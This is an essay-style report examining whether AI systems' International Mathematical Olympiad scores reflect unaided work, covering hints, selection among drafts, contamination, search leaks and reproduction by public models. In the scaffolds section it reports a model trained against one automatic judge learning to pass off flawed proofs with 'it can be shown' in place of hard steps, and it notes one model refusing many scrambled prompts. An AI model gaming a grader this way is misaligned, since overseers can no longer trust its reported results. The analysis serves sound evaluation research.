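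It's hard to call the check unofficial, since Dolinar, as the IMO's president, confirmed the score by name and, according to Reuters, the judges had certified the cooperating companies' results. But the grader and the coordinator, who were there, object to the procedure. Google said that the coordinators had used "the same criteria as for student solutions", which could be true even if they skipped most of the steps that students' scripts go through. Nobody has published how many coordinators read Google's proofs, whether the problem captains took part, or how they settled doubts.

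The missing steps probably made little difference to Google's score. A team leader argues for the student, so not having one would tend to lower a mark. Consultation among coordinators matters most for scripts with gaps, and Google's proofs of the first five problems were by all accounts complete and well written. Google published its proofs, as did OpenAI. The missing steps would have mattered much more for a system with 29 points and a lot of partial credit.

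### Is there any evidence of human help?

No published evidence shows that a person secretly wrote, corrected or steered a proof for either company in 2025. Mowshowitz, who went through the accusations at length, knew of no proof that OpenAI had cheated and thought it unlikely. He argued that the incentives weighed against cheating, because a fraud could come out and a company that had faked such an ability would later be unable to deliver it in a product.

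The style of the proofs is some evidence against a human author, since it's difficult to imagine an olympiad medallist ghost-writing in such a clipped, muttering way. Brown said on the podcast that the team had considered running the proofs through ChatGPT to make them more readable, but posted the originals for transparency. Neither company scored on problem 6, which is some evidence that they didn't have the official solutions. A company that had them could have submitted six correct proofs, although a careful cheat might have held one back. The missing solution is weaker evidence against a human helper, because hardly any human could solve problem 6 either. Wei doubted that he could solve it even with months to think and a big hint.

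These points make it unlikely that someone wrote the proofs by hand or copied them from a leak. They do much less to rule out a hint in the prompt or a person choosing the best of several drafts, because neither would leave a trace in the text. One commenter on the coordinator's post said they would call it cheating if the prompt for problem 4 contained the number 6 anywhere, since that number would give away part of the answer. OpenAI and Google had published their proofs by then but, as far as another commenter knew, not their prompts.

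Even the start of OpenAI's run is unclear. Edwards wrote that the organisers had shared the problems with several companies at the same time, including OpenAI. Brown wrote that OpenAI had not been in touch with the IMO, apart from his conversation with one organiser before the announcement. These accounts are hard to reconcile. If the organisers sent the problems, they would have a record of when OpenAI received them. If OpenAI took them from the web after the students had finished, only OpenAI knows when its run started and what else was online by then.

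The absence of any evidence of help is more reassuring the more likely it is that help would have been detected. If a reader starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that somebody gave a model undisclosed help, and thinks there was a 20 per cent chance that such help would have come to light by now, hearing nothing should lower the suspicion only to about 4 per cent. If an independent observer had watched the whole run, with a 95 per cent chance of noticing any help, and reported none, the suspicion should fall to about 0.25 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and readers would have to choose their own, but the gap between the two results matters more than the exact values.

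The situation in July 2025 was much closer to the first case. OpenAI's core team had three members, so few people could have reported anything improper. Both companies also had ordinary commercial reasons for saying little. Brown would not tell Reuters what the run had cost, beyond calling it "very expensive", and on the podcast he declined to explain how the system divided its work among parallel processes. From outside, a company hiding a helper would look much like one protecting its methods.

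In Asher's thread on the Lean forum, Shreyas Srinivas soon asked how much back and forth had taken place before the final proofs, and wanted the full experiment published before anyone drew conclusions from it. Terence Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed before the competition. This condition is sensible because a company that describes its method afterwards can choose which run to describe and leave out any that went badly.

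Huang and Yang soon got solutions to the same five problems from a publicly available model, so the scores can be explained without a mathematician's secret help. This makes concealed help less likely, but it doesn't show what happened in anyone else's run.

### The precedent of Deep Blue

Chess had a similar dispute in May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov lost the second game to play that seemed to him too subtle for a machine, and he suspected that a strong human player had intervened. He demanded the computer's logs, which recorded the moves it had considered and how it had rated them. IBM refused at the time and later published logs on the internet. Nobody has shown that a person chose any of the moves.

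Kasparov had asked for the right kind of evidence. The moves on the board could not show whether a person had helped the computer, because a good move is equally good whoever finds it, just as a correct proof earns seven points whoever writes it. But if a person had overruled the computer, the log should show that the computer had selected a different move, unless somebody had altered it. The delay mattered because a record that an arbiter copies during the game is much harder to doctor than one that the company releases later.

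In July 2025, OpenAI and Google put their finished proofs online. In one respect, this gave readers less to go on than Kasparov had against IBM's machine. He sat across the board from an IBM operator, and the machine had to answer each of his moves on the clock and in front of an audience. He knew when every move was made and that IBM could not replay a bad game in private. A comparable record of the olympiad runs would include the prompts, every attempt with its time, and the working behind the submitted proofs.

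## When do prompts, repeated attempts and computing power count as help?

Even if OpenAI and Google had published everything about their 2025 runs, including discarded drafts, people could still disagree about whether the models had help. A program that writes twenty proofs at once and submits one does something no student may do, but nobody outside the program has contributed anything. Whether that is fair depends on what the score is meant to measure.

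### Tao's argument about the format

Terence Tao used his hypothetical rule-bending team leader to argue that the capability of AI tools varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and assistance a tool gets and on how people report the results. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes him as saying that it is tempting to treat capability as a single quantity, so that a task either is or isn't within reach of current tools.

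Most of the team leader's changes to the exam have a counterpart among the AI entries. Google's 2024 systems had extra days and rewritten questions. Google's 2025 system combined several approaches, much as the six students could if the leader let them work on one problem together and tell each other what had failed. Huang and Yang's first prompts steered the model slightly. NVIDIA's 2026 system chose each submission from hundreds of proofs, while the leader has only six scripts.

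The leader's last trick, quietly withdrawing a team that has solved nothing, corresponds to developers not reporting poor results, which worried Kevin Buzzard. A developer can report every run of a system, as Huang did with all five runs of the physics agent, but readers still won't learn about projects whose developers report nothing.

In one of Tao's variations, the students still get four and a half hours, but they spend them in an expensive machine inside which months or even years pass. This is close to a literal description of an AI system, because a company can get more work done before the deadline by running more chips. NVIDIA used about 4,800 GPU-hours on the 2026 papers, equivalent to running one chip for 200 days.

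Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, unless someone other than the competitors controls the test conditions. He added that he was not criticising any particular result.

Mowshowitz replied that these objections are valid but matter mainly for comparing models of similar ability. He thought parallel attempts were entirely fair because an AI system can also run many processes at once in real work, much as a person's neurons fire at the same time. He also used Tao's own metaphor to argue that almost any high-school student given every change on the list except proof assistants, internet searches and very strong hints would still almost always score zero.

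He is probably right, which means a generous format cannot by itself explain a score of 35. But Tao was describing students already close to a bronze medal, for whom the format could decide whether they got gold. Riehl made a similar point in Scientific American, writing that students' scores would probably improve too if the rules allowed best-of-n. Both sides can be right, because Mowshowitz was asking whether the ability is real and Tao was asking how to compare it.

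The comparison with neurons justifies making many attempts only if the system itself chooses among them. If an employee chooses, part of the thinking takes place outside the system.

### How a scaffold drafts, checks and revises

Huang and Yang published the prompts for their 2025 scaffold, which takes a model through a cycle of drafting, checking and revising a proof. For the first draft, they tell the model to put rigour above reaching the right answer, and to present a partial result honestly instead of guessing the rest. For the check, they tell it to act as an IMO grader, going through the proof step by step and listing faults without repairing them. An optional review then removes mistaken complaints. If the model rejects a complaint when it revises the proof, it rewrites the passage more clearly. The scaffold abandons a proof if serious faults keep appearing.

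The grader's prompt distinguishes two kinds of fault. A critical error breaks the argument, for example by concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. The grader ignores everything that depends on this step. A justification gap is a step that may be true but isn't sufficiently justified. The grader assumes the step is true and continues checking, so one gap doesn't hide later faults.

The first drafts were mostly poor, and choosing the best of many such drafts still gives a low score. Huang and Yang cite results from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests. When MathArena took the best of 32 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro at the 2025 IMO problems, the model got 31.6 per cent of the marks. That is about 13 points, and a student needed 19 for bronze. With the scaffold, the same model solved five problems, enough for gold. The difference illustrates Tao's claim that capability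 is not a single quantity.

The scaffold's standard instructions contain human knowledge about how to work, such as the advice to read a proof as a hostile referee would, but none of them mentions a particular problem. Students get this kind of advice from their coaches too.

Later scaffolds are more elaborate. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built around a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. The model writes many proofs and grades them. It then either patches a promising proof or rewrites it using a different approach, and chooses its final submission by comparing proofs in pairs in a knockout tournament. The system scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO problems.

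Xiaohongshu also used a scaffold, or harness, to get its perfect score in 2026. According to van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, the company said it built an internal harness around a branch of its model. The harness generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The model and harness therefore earned the 42 points together, and people who download the released model get neither that branch nor the harness.

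Jerry Tworek, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had used "no evaluation harness" for its 2025 entry. The entry did divide its work among parallel processes, but OpenAI has not explained how. The model may have learned to coordinate them in training instead of relying on separate software. This makes little difference to whether it had help, because a model is working without a person whether it has learned to check its own proofs or is prompted to do so.

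### Who chooses the proof?

A calculation shows how much depends on which proof a system submits. Suppose a system makes 20 attempts at each problem, each with a probability of 0.2 of producing a correct proof. An automatic checker accepts 90 per cent of correct proofs and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and the system submits one accepted proof at random.

On average, 4 of the 20 proofs are correct, and the checker accepts 3.6 of them along with 1.6 of the 16 wrong ones. So about 69 per cent of accepted proofs are correct (3.6 out of 5.2). Since the checker almost never rejects all 20, this is also roughly the chance of success on a problem. The chance of solving all five problems is 0.69 to the fifth power, or about 16 per cent.

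If a mathematician who always recognises a correct proof chooses which attempt to submit, the system fails on a problem only when all 20 attempts are wrong. The probability of that is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1 per cent, so the chance of success is about 99 per cent on one problem and 94 per cent on all five. The model still writes every word of the submitted proofs, but the mathematician's selection means that it nearly always solves all five problems, which it would usually have failed to do otherwise.

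| How the system arrives at its submission | Success on one problem | Five out of five |
|---|---|---|
| It submits its only attempt | 20% | 0.03% |
| It makes 20 attempts and picks at random from those that pass one automatic check | 69% | 16% |
| It makes 20 attempts and picks at random from those that pass three independent checks | 95% | 79% |
| It makes 20 attempts and a person who is never wrong picks | 99% | 94% |

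Closing the gap between the second row and the last requires a better checker, not more computing power. A thousand attempts would produce many more accepted proofs, but the same share would be wrong, so the system would still succeed about 69 per cent of the time. In the third row, a proof must pass three checks that err independently. The system then rejects more good proofs but hardly ever submits a bad one.

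Chen and colleagues applied the same principle to checking proofs during training. They found that wrongly rejecting a proof usually removes only one candidate among many, while wrongly accepting one can teach the model to write more like it. They had learned this from an earlier model, which they trained against a single automatic judge. Its scores rose partly because it learned to write flawed proofs that the judge accepted, with "it can be shown" in place of the hardest steps. The newer process uses three judges and counts only the lowest score.

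The figures in the table assume that the attempts are independent, but real attempts by one model are not. Huang and Yang's scaffold failed on problem 6 of 2025 with all three models they tried. The Gemini version's proof wrongly assumed that every tile lies wholly to the left or wholly to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another. If a model tends to make a mistake like this, its twentieth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as its first. In the extreme case, where all 20 attempts at a problem succeed or fail together, the chance of success stays at 20 per cent or less, no matter who chooses which attempt to submit.

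Separate checks can share the same errors. NVIDIA's own judges and the jury of outside models were too generous on the same two problems. Human experts can also be wrong. OpenAI at first believed its attempt at the second First Proof problem was likely correct, but changed its view after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by others.

So the exact percentages are not estimates for any real system. But the calculation shows that a company could truthfully say "the model wrote every proof" and still leave out the most important thing an employee did. For OpenAI's 2025 run, the closest thing to an answer is Alexander Wei's remark that the model "knew" it had no correct solution to problem 6. If the model made that judgment for all six problems, the choice was its own. But Wei made the remark while declining to say much about the setup, and outsiders have no record to check it against.

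### The hints for problems 1 and 2

The hints in Huang and Yang's paper are a rare case where we can see exactly what people told a model. For problems 1 and 2, the first two versions of the paper gave only solutions that the model found after being told to use induction and coordinates. The model solved problems 3, 4 and 5 without hints. In *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, the commenter Jun Wu complained that the team had added many steps without publishing how they worked, and Mowshowitz said he had no time to find out "how much you have to cheat" to get such solutions.

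The problem itself helps show how much the first hint gave away. The points (a, b) whose coordinates are positive whole numbers with a + b at most n + 1 form a triangle. A set of n different lines covers all of these points, and a line is called sunny if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to determine how many of the lines can be sunny when n is at least 3.

Induction here means reducing the problem with n lines to the same problem with n − 1. The hint doesn't include a method for doing this. One way is to count the 3n − 3 points on the edge of the triangle. A line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n. When n is greater than 3, that is too few, so at least one line must run along a side, and that line is not sunny. Removing it and the points on it leaves a smaller triangle, one line fewer, and the same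 number of sunny lines. The solver can repeat this until only three lines are left, and then check by hand that the number of sunny lines can be 0, 1 or 3.

The hint supplied the outline of this argument, and the model had to find the counting step and handle the case of three lines. If the hint only saved the model some searching, as Huang and Yang argued, we can put a limit on the saving. If a solver knows ten standard methods and would spend the same effort on each, naming the right one saves at most nine tenths of the effort. A hint that one of the lines must run along a side would help much more, because it picks out one useful statement from an enormous number of possible ones.

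The second hint probably revealed less. Coordinates are a standard fallback for any geometry problem, so the main new information was that the calculation would be manageable.

Still, a person who had seen the problems chose to suggest induction for one and coordinates for the other. The third version of the paper addressed this objection with the hint-free solutions, which took more computing power. In the fourth version, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 also solved all five problems without hints, which is good evidence that the hints were unnecessary.

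Hints can do more than save computing power, because extra attempts help only if the system can recognise the good ones. Suppose that in the calculation above, removing a hint cuts the chance of a correct proof from 20 to 10 per cent per attempt. The checker would then accept as many wrong proofs as correct ones, and the system could not succeed more than half the time, however many attempts it made. A strict checker, such as one that requires five clean passes, makes it much more realistic to replace hints with computing power.

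The attention to hints may also have distracted people from the question of selection. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes a comment, apparently from the scaffold's makers, that it would be "non-trivial" for someone without a mathematical background to get the same score, and that they had spent some time carefully checking the solutions. This was good practice if they were only confirming a finished result, but if they used what they found to decide which run to present, they were doing what the mathematician does in the example.

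This is less of a worry because Huang and Yang later released the code for their scaffold. They report that MathArena ran it on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students held after the release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5 per cent with the scaffold and 57.7 per cent without it, so the scaffold evidently works without its makers there to make choices.

### Google's tips and example solutions

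Google's 2025 system also had general tips and a set of example solutions, which The Decoder describes as solutions to earlier IMO problems. Luong and Lockhart wrote that the system had "access" to the solutions, which could mean that the model trained on them or could consult them during the exam. Students are allowed to do only the first. In either case, old solutions give no information about a new problem unless it closely resembles an old one.

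Google's tips are harder to judge without their wording. Advice to try small cases or look for a quantity that never changes is ordinary coaching. Advice to consider arrangements based on square numbers when tiling a grid would look just as general, but in 2025 it would have pointed directly to the answer to problem 6. There is no sign that Google's tips included anything like this, and its system did not solve problem 6. But "general" is the company's own description, and a reader would need the text of the tips to confirm it.

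Vinay Ramasesh said a version without the IMO material reached the same score, which makes the tips less important. Huang and Yang's experiment with the hints was similar, except that they published the resulting proofs. According to The Decoder, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI said his company's system had used no IMO-specific context either.

### Where to draw the line

These cases suggest asking whether a form of help carries information about the particular problem and whether the developer disclosed it.

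A practical way to judge whether the proofs are the system's own work is to ask whether the developer could have chosen the help before anyone there had seen the problems. The number of chips, the number of attempts, the checking prompts and a list of general tips all pass if the developer did choose them in advance, because they can't contain the idea for a problem nobody there had seen. If the developer discloses them, the score is a fair measure of that system with that much computing power. If it doesn't, the proofs are still the system's own work, but nobody can sensibly compare the score with a student's or another model's.

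A hint chosen for problem 1 fails this test, however mild it is. So does a person's choice among twenty drafts, because it tells the system which of its ideas about this problem was right. Restarting a run because an engineer has read the partial output and seen that it is going nowhere also fails, even if the prompt stays the same. If the developer discloses such help, the result is reported as joint work by people and a machine, and readers can try to judge how much the people added, as they could with Huang and Yang's hints. It becomes concealed aid when the developer hides the help and presents the score as the machine's alone.

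If Xiaohongshu kept to its ban on human intervention in its 2026 run, no employee chose the proofs. But the ban doesn't cover the tools in the harness. A program that checks arithmetic would pass the test, while a web search that could find solutions posted after the students' exam would fail it.

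## Could the models have seen the problems or answers before?

A model might have found the solution through a web search or seen it in its training data, or somebody might have leaked the problem before the exam. A check for one of these often misses the others.

A company that got hold of the team leaders' shortlist before the exam could train a model on the problems or, far more easily, put the key ideas in the prompt. Short of a confession or an incriminating email, the best protection is a dated fingerprint of the model and its prompts, a short code computed from the files that no longer matches if anyone changes them. The company gives this fingerprint to an outsider before the shortlist goes out.

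After the exam, people post solutions online, and a developer may train its next model on them without meaning to. This is possible only if the solutions were posted before the developer finished collecting its training data, and the developer can search that data to see whether it happened.

A close variant of the problem may also have been in print for years, perhaps in a national contest or a training book. Even a model that was finished before the exam could then have been trained on the variant. To detect this, someone has to find the older problem.

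Finally, a system with web access can find the solution while it is working. A complete log of its searches and the pages it opened would show whether this happened.

### What dates can rule out

The simplest check is whether the model was finished before the exam. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test models on new contests within hours or days and flag any model released after the contest. They concede that a company could update a closed model in that time, but argue that training on new data takes much longer. This is a good argument against accidental contamination, but a much weaker one against deliberate cheating, because someone can paste a solution into the prompt without retraining the model.

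Release dates can't show whether the models that OpenAI and Google used in July 2025 had seen the problems or answers, because neither model was public. Only the companies know when they last changed the models. But both companies announced their scores within a week of the exam, which left little time for solutions to enter the training data by accident.

Comparing a public model's release date with the exam date can help distinguish between similar results. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang claim to avoid contamination "for models released before the competition". That covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 but not GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, about three weeks after the exam. All three models solved five problems with the pipeline, but GPT-5's result is weaker evidence because its training data could have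 included the problems.

### The physics agent with five perfect scores

Developers often publish a knowledge cutoff, the stated end date of a model's training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind Huang's physics agent, has a cutoff of January 2025. Students sat the physics theory exam on 21 July 2025, so if the cutoff is accurate, the training data can't have included the problems.

Huang thinks this is too optimistic. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, and the published cutoff usually refers to this stage. They then train it on a smaller set of high-quality reasoning problems, which can include newer material without making the cutoff false. Google released the model on 19 February 2026, seven months after the exam, and a recent olympiad with worked solutions would be an obvious addition to that set.

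The five perfect runs show that the score was not luck, but a model that had memorised the solutions would also succeed every time, so the runs do not make contamination less likely. Huang turned off web search, so the main concern is that the model saw the problems or answers in training.

Some details make simple recitation unlikely. The agent wrote several drafts of each answer and merged them. In one part of the second problem, 5 of the 20 drafts gave a force the wrong sign, so that it pulled a mass back to the origin instead of pushing it away. A model reciting the official answer should not have made this mistake a quarter of the time. Huang suspects that the model had seen too many problems about springs, where the force does pull back. The agent also solved some parts by methods very different from the official ones. When Huang asked the model to review the exam materials, it found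 errors that he had not seen anyone mention online, such as two figures that contradict each other.

Still, a model can benefit from a solution it has only partly memorized. Whenever the agent merged a draft that had the right sign with one that had the wrong sign, it kept the right one. Careful checking would explain this, but so would partial memorization of the answer.

Earlier scores also don't show whether contamination helped. Huang knows of only one other evaluation on this exam that both avoided contamination and used human graders. In it, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.5 out of 30. Huang's agent scored 6.5 points more, which could be due to a better model, a better agent or contamination. A much cleaner test would be to run Huang's agent, unchanged, on the 2026 theory exam, which students sat after Google released the model it uses.

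### Comparing old problems with new ones

If models remember old problems, they should do better on them than on new problems of the same difficulty. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a short-answer qualifier for the US olympiad, and used students' results to adjust for difficulty. If a model had no special advantage on the older problems, its two scores should fall at about the same percentile among each year's students.

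Many models scored 10 to 20 per cent higher on the 2024 AIME than this method predicts, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 per cent higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data. Without the HMMT comparison, one could attribute the AIME gap to differences in difficulty, since problems that are equally hard for students may not be equally hard for models.

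Problems in a new contest can also resemble older ones. The same team used an AI research tool to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. It found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. These were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results. However, a search like this can miss a problem in an old book, or one with the same mathematics but a different story.

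Another test checks whether a model has memorized the text itself. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025) describes a collection of 350 problems that its compilers took from printed magazines and textbooks to avoid material already online. They joined each problem to its answer, picked five places in the combined text and checked whether a model could predict the next few words. This can detect a model that has memorized the text, but not one that remembers the idea of a solution in other words.

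The most reliable way to get new problems is to write them. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports how human experts graded models on 18 new problems written by IMO medallists and on the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. The models included the Google system that had scored 35 points at the IMO.

| System | US olympiad 2025 | New problems |
|---|---|---|
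| Grok 4 Heavy (xAI) | 76.2% | 11.1% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 52.4% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's scaffold | 52.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO version (Google) | 69.0% | 61.1% |

Grok's fall is suspicious, although the graders gave it zero on three of the new problems because it failed to respond. Even full marks on all three would have raised its score on the new problems only to 27.8 per cent. The new problems may also have been harder than the US ones, which would explain part of every fall in the table.

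Google's system lost much less. It scored 61.1 per cent, or about 26 points out of 42 on an average paper, which it could hardly have done by reciting solutions to old problems. But these are Google's own tests, which the company used while developing the system and ran on about 170 internal models. Balunovic and colleagues count choosing a model by its test score as a form of contamination, even if the model never trains on the problems. If Google chose among versions this way, the 61.1 per cent is probably somewhat too high.

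Contamination can raise scores substantially without being obvious. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) deliberately trained models on test questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by more than 50 percentage points in some cases, while the models' ability to predict general text barely changed. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) audited 47 public models and found that contamination raised most scores without changing the ranking much. Stable rankings are reassuring for someone choosing between models, but inflated scores still matter for a gold-medal claim because it compares a model's score with a cutoff based on students' scores.

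### Changing the problems

Researchers can also alter an old problem and see whether a model still solves it. Luong and colleagues did this with 400 olympiad problems that have short answers. They renamed points, changed numbers, added irrelevant information or recast the problem in different terms. Five models lost between 1.8 and 3.5 percentage points overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, fell from 71.7 to 68.2 per cent. (The paper's text mentions a gap of up to 11.2 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini, but its table gives 3.5 points.)

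So these models were not getting most of their marks by repeating stored answers. The test is weaker evidence of whether they remembered the solution methods, since many of the changes left those intact. Some changes made the problems harder, so even the small fall in marks may not be due to memory.

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) tried to separate these effects in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*. They took 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, and made five versions of each. Four only renamed the variables, sometimes with misleading names or strings of random letters. The fifth changed the mathematical setting and the answer but kept the plan of the proof. For example, the fifth version of a 1938 problem about the shape of a buoy replaced two cones with one.

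Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 78.4 per cent of the original problems, 73 to 75 per cent with new names, and 63.5 per cent in the new settings. OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.5 per cent on the originals to 38.6 per cent in the new settings. These falls could mean that the models had memorised many of the originals, or that the new settings made some problems harder. When another model compared each pair without seeing the results, it rated 487 of the rewritten problems as harder. On the 537 pairs it rated as equally hard, the average score across 18 models fell by only 3.4 points, from 21.5 to 18.1 per cent.

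Hao and colleagues also note that most of the problems from before 2017 came from books available only as scans, so a model is less likely to have trained on their exact text. If they are right, part of the fall must have another cause, such as difficulty in applying a plan in a new setting. That would be a weakness in the models' reasoning, but not evidence that anyone had leaked them the answers.

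A model that has memorised the solutions can also pass such a test. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled AIME problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing the words or writing the text around the edge of a rectangle. The strongest models mostly coped, though Claude refused many of the prompts. The average accuracy of models with downloadable weights fell by up to 54 per cent. But the instructions told every model how to undo the scrambling and to recover the original problem before solving it. A strong model could do that and then recite a memorised solution. The result therefore shows that the strong models can handle strange text, but it is hardly evidence against contamination.

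Altered problems are therefore most informative when the change makes the old solution fail but leaves the difficulty about the same. Such changes are hard to make, and someone who knows the mathematics has to check each one.

### Finding the answer during the test

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that search the web before answering. The test used medical exam questions, many of which are on websites together with their answers. For 60 of 100 questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page that contained both the question and its answer.

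It got 99 per cent right with web search and 97 per cent without, so it may not have needed those pages. The effect of a leaked answer is clearer in the logs of another agent, Tongyi Deep Research. On one set of questions, the agent came across the answer 39 times. Its provisional answer was right in 8 per cent of these cases just before it saw the page and in 90 per cent just after. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4 per cent across the six sets of questions.

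A leak could matter much more at an olympiad, because a system that finds a complete proof only has to rewrite it. A full log of Xiaohongshu's 2026 run would show whether any of the system's tools reached a page with a solution.

Wang and colleagues recommend publishing search logs, keeping test questions private and giving agents a closed collection of sources. For an olympiad, the organisers could freeze such a collection before the exam, so that a system could look up a theorem but not this year's solutions. Restricting a search to reputable sources does not always prevent leaks. An agent called Valyu found no leaked answers to the 100 exam questions, probably because it searched curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. But on questions based on PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78 per cent.

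### The unusual lemma for problem 1

In July 2025 a forum reader compared OpenAI's and Google's proofs for problem 1, about sunny lines. OpenAI's took the approach the reader expected most people to take. Google's was less intuitive but neater, because it proved a general lemma that also handled an awkward case. This made the reader "a little bit suspicious" that Google's training data had contained essentially the same problem. If it had not, the reader thought the proof was extra impressive.

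The awkward step is showing that exactly two sunny lines are impossible. Another reader replied that the usual approach isn't too difficult here, and there is indeed a short argument. Suppose induction has reduced the problem to three lines covering a triangle of six points, and two of the lines are sunny. The third is then parallel to one side of the triangle.

If the third line does not run along that side, the two sunny lines must cover all three points on the side, but each can pass through only one of them. If it does, three points remain, and any line through two of them is parallel to a side, so the two sunny lines can cover only two of them. This may not be Google's argument, but it shows that a solver can find a neat proof by studying the problem, so the lemma's neatness is weak evidence of recall.

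Finding an older problem with the same lemma in Google's training data would largely confirm the suspicion. Anyone can look for such a problem, but only Google can check whether it is in the data. If outsiders found nothing, the question would stay open, because the source might be an obscure book.

Google could also give the same version of its model an altered problem, in which lines parallel to one particular side of the triangle count as sunny. A sunny line can then cover two of the last three points, so exactly two sunny lines become possible. A model that is reciting the original answer might still claim that two is impossible. Google would have to repeat the test with several different changes, since any solver can misread one question. The model's working from July 2025 would also help if it showed the lemma developing out of small cases.

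Even if the suspicion were right, it would affect only 7 of Google's 35 points, though losing them would put the score below the gold cutoff. But OpenAI's model solved the same problem by the ordinary route, so a score of 35 did not require the lemma.

### How much the secrecy protects

The IMO's secrecy protects well against accidental contamination. If a developer finished a model before the students opened the papers, the model can't have trained on the solutions unless someone leaked them. The Jury also tries to avoid known problems, which makes it less likely that the model trained on a close variant, but the Jury can't know every problem ever set.

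This protection is temporary. The 2025 problems are a clean test only for models finished before mid-July 2025, so a high score on them from a 2026 model means much less. The protection also does little against deliberate cheating if companies get the problems only after the students' exam, as they did in 2026.

Secrecy also doesn't keep a solver from knowing the techniques that a new problem requires, and it isn't meant to. Students learn them by practising on old problems. A technique applies to many problems, and the solver still has to choose it, adapt it and fill in the steps, whereas a recalled solution already includes that work and applies only to one problem or a very similar one.

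A model can also know a technique and use it where it doesn't apply. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested this by changing problems slightly so that the original method fails. In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1 in 12, because 10 of the 120 trios do. In the altered version, the three are picked in order, and the question is how likely the second presenter is to sit next to both the first and the third. The person in the middle seat must then present second, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1 in 36.

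Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, got this right in only 10 of 20 trials. In about a third of its wrong answers, it treated the new condition as the old one. It could count trios, which is a legitimate technique, but it did not account for the order, which now mattered.

Most real solutions probably involve both memory and new work. *ReverseMath* (2026) cites evidence that memorisation can coexist with genuine reasoning, which makes the two hard to separate by checking only the final answer. For instance, a model might remember from an old tiling problem that square numbers matter, but still have to find the arrangement and prove that nothing better exists. A student who did the same would deserve full marks. Contamination is a problem when so much of the solution comes from memory that the model would fail on a slightly different problem.

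## Can outsiders get the same scores with models anyone can run?

Outsiders have reached similar scores, though not with the systems the companies announced. In 2026, for example, several public models scored 42 points in unofficial tests.

A model that anyone can run may be hosted or open-weight, and the difference matters for detecting concealed aid. Outsiders using a hosted model send the problem to a company's servers. They control the prompt but have to trust the company about what the servers do, such as whether they run a web search in the background. An open-weight model's trained parameters are free to download, so outsiders can run it on a machine with no internet connection, where nobody at the company can help.

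### Public models on the 2025 problems

In July 2025 MathArena gave the new IMO problems to models released before the exam, and human judges marked the proofs. None reached bronze level, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 13 points. Days later OpenAI and Google announced scores of 35 points each. A reader who knew only these results could reasonably have suspected that the two companies had used more than a language model.

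Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* gives a reason to be less suspicious. When its author counted the best of four answers to each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved one of medium difficulty, rated 25 on the informal MOHS scale. A model that sometimes finds such a proof may only need a better way to pick out and repair its good attempts.

The author had made a similar observation in March 2025, when no model did well at first on that year's US olympiad. Models such as OpenAI's o3-mini already seemed to have much of the ability needed for many of the problems, including one rated 30. Google's Deep Think had solved that problem by May, so the author saw its IMO score as "simply realizing this latent potential".

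Huang and Yang's pipeline then got five complete solutions out of the same model, so MathArena's low score understated what public models could do. A failed reproduction may only mean that outsiders used a weaker method than the company did.

Huang and Yang checked the solutions themselves, so their marks are less independent than MathArena's, but anyone who doubts a proof can read it.

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its open-weight model, DeepSeekMath-V2, had also solved five of the six problems. DeepSeek had trained one model to find faults in proofs and used its assessments to train another to write proofs. Outsiders could run this specialised proof-writing model on their own machines. At the time, they still could not run OpenAI's olympiad model, and Google's was apparently open only to selected testers.

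But the 2025 problems had been public for four months by then, so DeepSeek's result is weaker evidence than Huang and Yang's of what a model could do in July. The score is also DeepSeek's own, not an official IMO mark.

### Public models on the 2026 problems

Deedy Das, the investor who tested several models, put his results in a public repository. It lists perfect scores of 42 for three models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The next model scored 28, one point below the gold cutoff. The press report listed four perfect scores, but the repository is the better source.

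Kimi K3 took 17.4 hours, nearly twice the nine hours that students get. Its result is evidence that a public model can solve all six problems, but not that it can do so in the time allowed.

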